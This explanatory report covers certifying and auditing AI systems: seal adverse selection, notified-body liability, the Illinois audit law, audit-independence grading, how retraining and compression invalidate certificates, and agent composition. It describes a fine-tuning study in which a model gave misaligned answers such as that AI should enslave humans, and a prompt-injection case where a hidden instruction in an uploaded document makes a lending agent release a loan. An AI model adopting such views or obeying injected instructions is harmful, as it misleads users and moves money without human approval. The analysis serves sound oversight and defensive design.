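A certificate should raise a reader's confidence only if good candidates get it more often than bad ones. TRUSTe had given its seal to about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in the data and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. Economists call this adverse selection. A site with something to hide may gain more from a seal than a site people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply.

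TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on applicants' self-assessments. As Edelman (2006) pointed out, a certifier like this earns a fee for each certificate it issues and nothing when it rejects an applicant. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. That may well be true, but a certifier can reject 12% of a bad group of applicants and still certify sites that are worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet the privacy requirements. Edelman's data therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to what most visitors cared about, not that TRUSTe misapplied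 its own rules.

The other certifier, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 287 ordinary sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and later stopped accepting new ones, apparently because few sites had chosen to join.

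### What a certifier of a quality system must inspect

The breast implants of the French manufacturer PIP carried a CE marking, and the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system as a notified body. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Courts had already disagreed about whether the company was liable. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then found it not liable.

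The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) answered questions from the German Federal Court of Justice about the 1993 directive on medical devices. According to a press release on the judgment, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The EU court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim damages from them.

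This made the duty to inspect depend on warning signs, which a careful fraudster tries not to leave. A notified body could therefore check only the paperwork PIP chose to provide, and miss the industrial silicone, without necessarily breaking the directive.

The judgment doesn't interpret the AI Act, and a court might read that law differently. But an audit of a software company's quality management system has a similar weakness. The company could keep excellent records for version 4.2 of its model and sell lenders something else. Unlike a surgeon with an implant, a lender can ask for cryptographic evidence of which model it is using, but the company's auditors don't necessarily check for this.

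### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York also require large developers to be open about catastrophic risks, but neither requires an independent audit.

The audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A company that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

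Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention access to the weights. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

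Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Act's audits as audits of "model risks and mitigations", but the Act requires an audit of compliance. The developer must publish and follow a framework that sets out, among other things, the point at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. An auditor could therefore issue a clean report to a company that fully followed a weak framework.

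The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor may still expect a lenient report to bring in next year's contract. The Act includes none of the four changes tested in Gujarat, which were assigning auditors, paying them from a central fund, repeating their work and rewarding accuracy. It does require a description of the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, which might help outsiders recognise a superficial audit.

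### British and European plans for better assessors

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, September 2025) counts 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certification. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market. The government committed to a fund for new assurance methods and to a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession and a skills framework.

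The roadmap also covers assessors' access to information. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that companies may withhold information from assessors as a precaution if they lack clear guidance. The trade association techUK expects the consortium to collect good examples of how developers and assessors share information. None of these measures requires a company to give assessors access to its records, and the three main commitments don't change who pays the assessor.

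The government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, which doesn't show whether the present government supports the plan. Work continued in the summer of 2026. In June, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* described the roles of the consortium's members, with BCS, the computing institute, leading on professional standards. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, lists the fund at £11 million.

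The European Commission is working on requirements for outside evaluators of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable ones. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), these requirements cover evaluators hired by the providers, but not the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint.

At a workshop in July, the European Commission's AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part and wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, states that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes its views as subject to change.

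A score could help a developer or regulator recognise an evaluator that gets most of its income from one client. But the Commission chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some may have helped shape the criteria that the Commission will later apply to them.

### Grading the independence of an audit

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions. The method is designed for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and for audits in which another AI does some of the checking.

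One question is who controls the auditor. Self-review by the company gets 0, and review by another team in the same reporting line gets 1. Review by a separate organisation that the company pays, the usual arrangement for outside audits of algorithms, gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. An Illinois audit could therefore get at most 2, while an audit under Gujarat's new payment system would come much closer to 3.

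Another question is whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it checks. If both use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly their misses are correlated. Then both miss it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the system and the auditor each miss 20% of faults independently, both miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and at a correlation of 1, the auditor finds nothing that the system missed. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and no number provides more than the equivalent of two.

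The last score depends on who could have falsified the evidence. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Records get 2 if nobody can alter them unnoticed after a certain point, and 3 if attested hardware protects them from the start. The spreadsheets of predictions that BSI accepts from clients would get at most 1.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so excellent logs can't make up for a company auditing itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure comes from a formula with assumed inputs, including how often the team would report a fault, not from real audits. They also acknowledge that a badly designed audit can get a high grade for evidence that is well attested but irrelevant. They consider a conventional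 model audit sufficient for a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide on.

### The industry's objections

Providers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor that obtained the weights could copy a model that was very expensive to train, and an auditor with several AI companies as clients might accidentally pass on secrets. Privacy law restricts who can see some of the training data, and export controls may bar foreign auditors from some information.

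Other industries handle similar problems with "clean rooms", where a few named people can read documents but not take them away. Testing in secure hardware could let auditors examine a model without seeing its weights, but experiments with one such system at Anthropic have so far used only small models that weren't in commercial use. Strict secrecy also makes audits harder to check, because when an auditor can't copy anything, a second auditor can repeat the work only if the company keeps the same evidence and gives access to it again.

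Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. If a year of auditing at the highest levels cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold. But a small software company could hardly afford even a $300,000 AAL-1 audit. It doesn't need one for its credit-scoring model, because a laboratory can measure the model's error rate from its outputs and past loans.

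The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. The accountants' institute ICAEW lists skills and talent shortages among the main challenges the British government found. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit. Excluding all these experts could leave too few auditors, so the researchers propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company and other team members disclose theirs. Former employees could also work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit.

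A long shortage of competent auditors would make compulsory audits risky. If every large developer needs a report by a fixed date, less competent auditors will offer their services, and a company that wants an easy audit will be able to hire one of them.

Lenders could avoid part of the payment problem by paying for tests themselves. Several lenders that use the same credit-scoring model could contribute to a common fund, have an accreditation body pick a laboratory at random, and pay a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. The software company would only have to let the laboratories submit applications, so it could keep its weights secret.

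## How changes to a model end a certificate's validity

A group of lenders could pay two laboratories to test version 4.2 of the credit-scoring model and get an accurate result. If the software company retrains the model the next month, the result still holds for version 4.2, but the lenders no longer use that version.

Five kinds of change can make a true certificate false. The last column shows whether the fingerprint of the weights would reveal the change.

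| Change | Example | Claim that may become false | New fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The company retrains the scoring model on newer loans | "At most 10% of decisions are wrong" | Yes |
| New instructions or tools | A lender rewrites its chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before each conversation) or lets it look up accounts | "The chatbot doesn't reveal customers' data" | No |
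| Compression | A hosting company stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Any measured accuracy | Yes |
| New use | A lender uses the consumer-loan model for mortgages | "Suitable for the lender's decisions" | No |
| New people or cases | A recession begins, or the lender starts lending to students | "At most 10% of decisions are wrong" | No |

A customer such as a lender can cause some of these changes without the software company knowing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off in its hiring software through the vendor's settings page. This may change the risks to candidates even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE adds that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

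### Measured effects of fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security holes into code without telling the user. When asked a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a class. A certifier who retested only the model's coding ability after such an update would have missed the misaligned answers.

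Compression often has a smaller effect, but the size of that effect is hard to predict. Solberg's whole-number models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. The 4-bit model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit one, though part of that gap had other causes.

A model's error rate can also stay the same while its individual decisions change. Suppose the original credit-scoring model and a compressed copy each get 800 of 10,000 loans wrong, but their decisions differ on 200 loans. On each of those 200, one model is right and the other is wrong, so the copy must have corrected 100 mistakes and made 100 new ones. The certified error rate of 8% still holds, but 100 borrowers get a wrong decision that the certified version would have got right.

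Hosted models can differ from the advertised version without any announcement. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to Meta's published Llama weights and to 31 commercial services that claimed to run them. At 11 of the services, the answers differed statistically from those of the published weights. The test compares only outputs, so any customer with a copy of the weights can repeat it, but it doesn't show why the answers differ or whether they are worse. Cryptographic proofs of which model is running would establish its identity more directly.

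### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that occurs after the system went on sale or into use and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

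A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the lender already using it. But CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

The definition of substantial modification doesn't cover everything that can make a certificate false. A recession could double a model's error rate, but it wouldn't count as a substantial modification because it doesn't change the AI system. The provider would have to detect the problem through the monitoring that the Act requires after sale. It is less clear whether switching a model from consumer loans to mortgages counts. Both uses fall under the same entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one entry.

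For retraining, the important words are "foreseen or planned". According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that engineers retrain every month and release by hand may not fit that description. But the general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so the software company could probably rely on that instead.

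The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the company to describe the planned changes in detail, describe the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and include dated and signed test reports that also cover those changes. A vague plan such as "we will retrain when necessary" would be unlikely to meet this requirement. Yet the company assesses its own credit-scoring model, so it is the first to judge both whether its plan is specific enough and whether a later version stays within it. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment; a broader one means fewer assessments later.

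Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so lead to a new assessment. The company could therefore need a new assessment for moving the model to another operating system, but not for replacing all its weights according to plan.

Trials of new versions raise a similar difficulty, because companies often send a random share of real users to an updated model. If the software company sent 5% of a lender's 200,000 yearly applications to an unassessed version, 10,000 applications would get a score that no certificate covered. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions under regulation, with a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

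*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the subjects on which the Commission plans guidance. CERRE wants that guidance to exclude routine updates from the definition, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. As a safeguard, it suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Companies that update their products often would benefit from a narrow definition, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. CERRE states that its research is independent of its members.

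### How long a notified body's certificate lasts

A certificate from a notified body expires even if the system does not change. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act sets a maximum of four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as face recognition, and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend a certificate after reassessing the system, each time by up to the same maximum. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

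A company that retrained its face-recognition model every month would release 48 versions before a four-year certificate expired. The European Commission's *Annex VII* therefore requires the provider to tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It may also retest the system during its periodic audits of the company.

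None of this applies to the credit-scoring model, because no notified body assesses it. Article 44 sets no expiry date for its provider's declaration, and the software company decides for itself whether a change is substantial. The compliance officer should check which version the declaration names and when the company last updated it.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance, but it reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before significantly changing an authorised device. As McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains, a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can avoid a new application each time.

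The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and issued a version dated August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

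An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for future changes. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that specifies what level of change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also give the measures and acceptance criteria for testing changes within its scope.

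A similar plan for the credit-scoring model might allow monthly retraining on newer loans with the same inputs and network design. Each new version would have to pass a test on 10,000 loans not used to train it, and the gap between its refusal rates for women and men could not exceed a fixed limit. The plan would not cover adding applicants' bank statements as an input. The AI Act gives the software company a reason to write such a plan, but no outside body has to approve it.

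### Twelve versions of the credit-scoring model

Suppose the software company retrains the model every month. The lender gets 200,000 applications a year, or about 16,700 a month, and refuses 5% of them. It learns after a year whether a borrower is repaying. At most 10% of decisions are allowed to be wrong, and a laboratory charges €20,000 to test a model on 10,000 loans (the prices here are invented). A certifier could respond in three ways.

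**Every version should be recertified.** Twelve tests a year cost €240,000. About 15,800 loans reach their first anniversary each month, so the laboratory has enough new cases. The software company must not see these loans until the laboratory has tested the next version on them, but it can use them for training afterwards.

Twelve tests also give weak versions more chances to pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the Hoeffding margin from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, so a version with a measured error rate of 8% still passes.

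Smaller tests would save money but fail some good models. With about 3,750 loans and the uncorrected margin, a version would need a measured error rate of 8% or less to pass, and one whose true rate was exactly 8% would fail about half the time. Even the full test relies on loans made a year earlier, so if the lender began accepting many more students in January, the laboratory couldn't measure the model's errors on them until the following January.

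**Certify the process of change.** The certifier reviews the company's plan, lets the company test each version itself, and has the laboratory retest three of the twelve versions, chosen at random. That costs €60,000 a year plus the review. If one version is bad, the laboratory has a 75% chance of not picking it. If three are bad, it still misses all of them 38% of the time:

(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) ≈ 0.38.

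A plan can also allow a model's accuracy to decline slowly. If each version may be up to 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, a model that starts with an 8% error rate could reach 10.2% after eleven updates, even if the company follows the plan every time. The plan therefore also needs a fixed limit, and the certifier should compare each version with the one it originally examined. CERRE's periodic check for accumulated changes addresses the same problem.

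With continuous monitoring, the lender's software tracks applications, scores and refusals as they arrive. It would normally count about 830 refusals a month, so 1,000 would be far more than chance could explain. To find out whether the model or the applicants had changed, the lender could run the same 5,000 stored applications through the old and new versions of the model, since any difference in the results would have to come from the model.

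Monitoring avoids laboratory fees, but the lender needs staff to investigate alarms. If it tracks 20 figures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. The lender also learns about harm only after it happens. Suppose the January version refuses the usual number of people but gets 12% of decisions wrong instead of 8%. It would make about 670 additional wrong decisions that month. By the time the lender could see this in loan outcomes, the company would have replaced the model twelve times. Those outcomes would also leave out the people the model wrongly refused, because they never received loans.

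Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue for continuous monitoring of AI agents because audits at fixed dates can't keep up with them. They point to cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constantly measuring whether their defences work. They compared thirteen audit frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached the top level of the benchmark, but they also designed the benchmark, and it assesses a framework's structure, not how many faults the framework catches.

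Under the amended EU law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring.

For the credit-scoring model, it is probably best to test every version automatically and monitor the model as well. Once the laboratory has written the test program, running it on a new version and a new set of loans should cost much less than the first test. Automatic testing is harder for a large language model whose certificate rests on skilled attackers or staff interviews. Even the least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks to months, so a model updated every month could be out of date before the auditors finished.

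### Certificates for the parts of an agent

Suppose the lender builds an agent from three certified parts. One program reads payslips, the credit-scoring model estimates the risk, and a language model writes to applicants and can trigger the release of a loan through the payment system. According to the European Commission, AI agents aren't a separate category under the AI Act, and the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

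Adding the parts' error rates gives an upper limit on how often at least one part fails, provided each rate holds for the inputs that part gets inside the agent. If the payslip reader gets 1% of payslips wrong, the scoring model gets 8% of decisions wrong and the language model misstates 2% of results, the limit is 1 + 8 + 2 = 11% of cases, whether or not the failures are independent. But if the laboratory tested the scoring model on incomes that staff had checked, its 8% doesn't apply when the payslip reader turns €3,000 into €300.

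Proofs have the same requirement. Suppose one proof shows that program f turns every input in set X into an output in set Y, and another shows that program g behaves correctly on every input in set Z. Together they guarantee correct behaviour for g(f(x)) for every x in X only if everything in Y is also in Z. Two certifiers who work separately have no reason to check this.

CERRE gives an invented example of a hospital with four separately assessed systems. System A rates patients' risk before surgery. System B uses that rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses less sensitive alarms for those A rated low-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges. A's supplier recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan made in advance, so it probably isn't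 a substantial modification. But "low-risk" now describes a different group of patients, and B and C may receive ratings outside the range on which their suppliers validated them. C's alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed C.

An agent can also cause harm when every part meets the terms of its certificate. For example, a lender might connect a language model to a payment system that has been proven to send exactly the requested amount to the requested account. The model passed its safety tests when it could only write text. If an applicant uploads a document with a hidden instruction to approve the loan and the model follows it, the payment system will send the money as requested, and its proof will still be correct.

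Neither certificate covers the guarantee the lender needs, that no money leaves without a loan officer's approval. Ordinary software could enforce this by rejecting any payment that lacks an officer's digital signature. A certifier could test that software, or even prove that it enforces the rule, without predicting what the language model will do.

The framework by Lupo and colleagues combines pass-or-fail results for individual claims into a result for each system and then for the whole organisation. A failed part therefore shows up in the organisation's result, but a dangerous combination of parts shows up only if someone has written a test for it. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, not counting longer sequences or the order in which it uses the tools.

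A certificate for an agent would have to identify the model, the system prompt, the tools and what each tool is allowed to do, and specify which changes require a new test. If five suppliers each update one part of the agent once a month, on different days, the agent changes 60 times a year.
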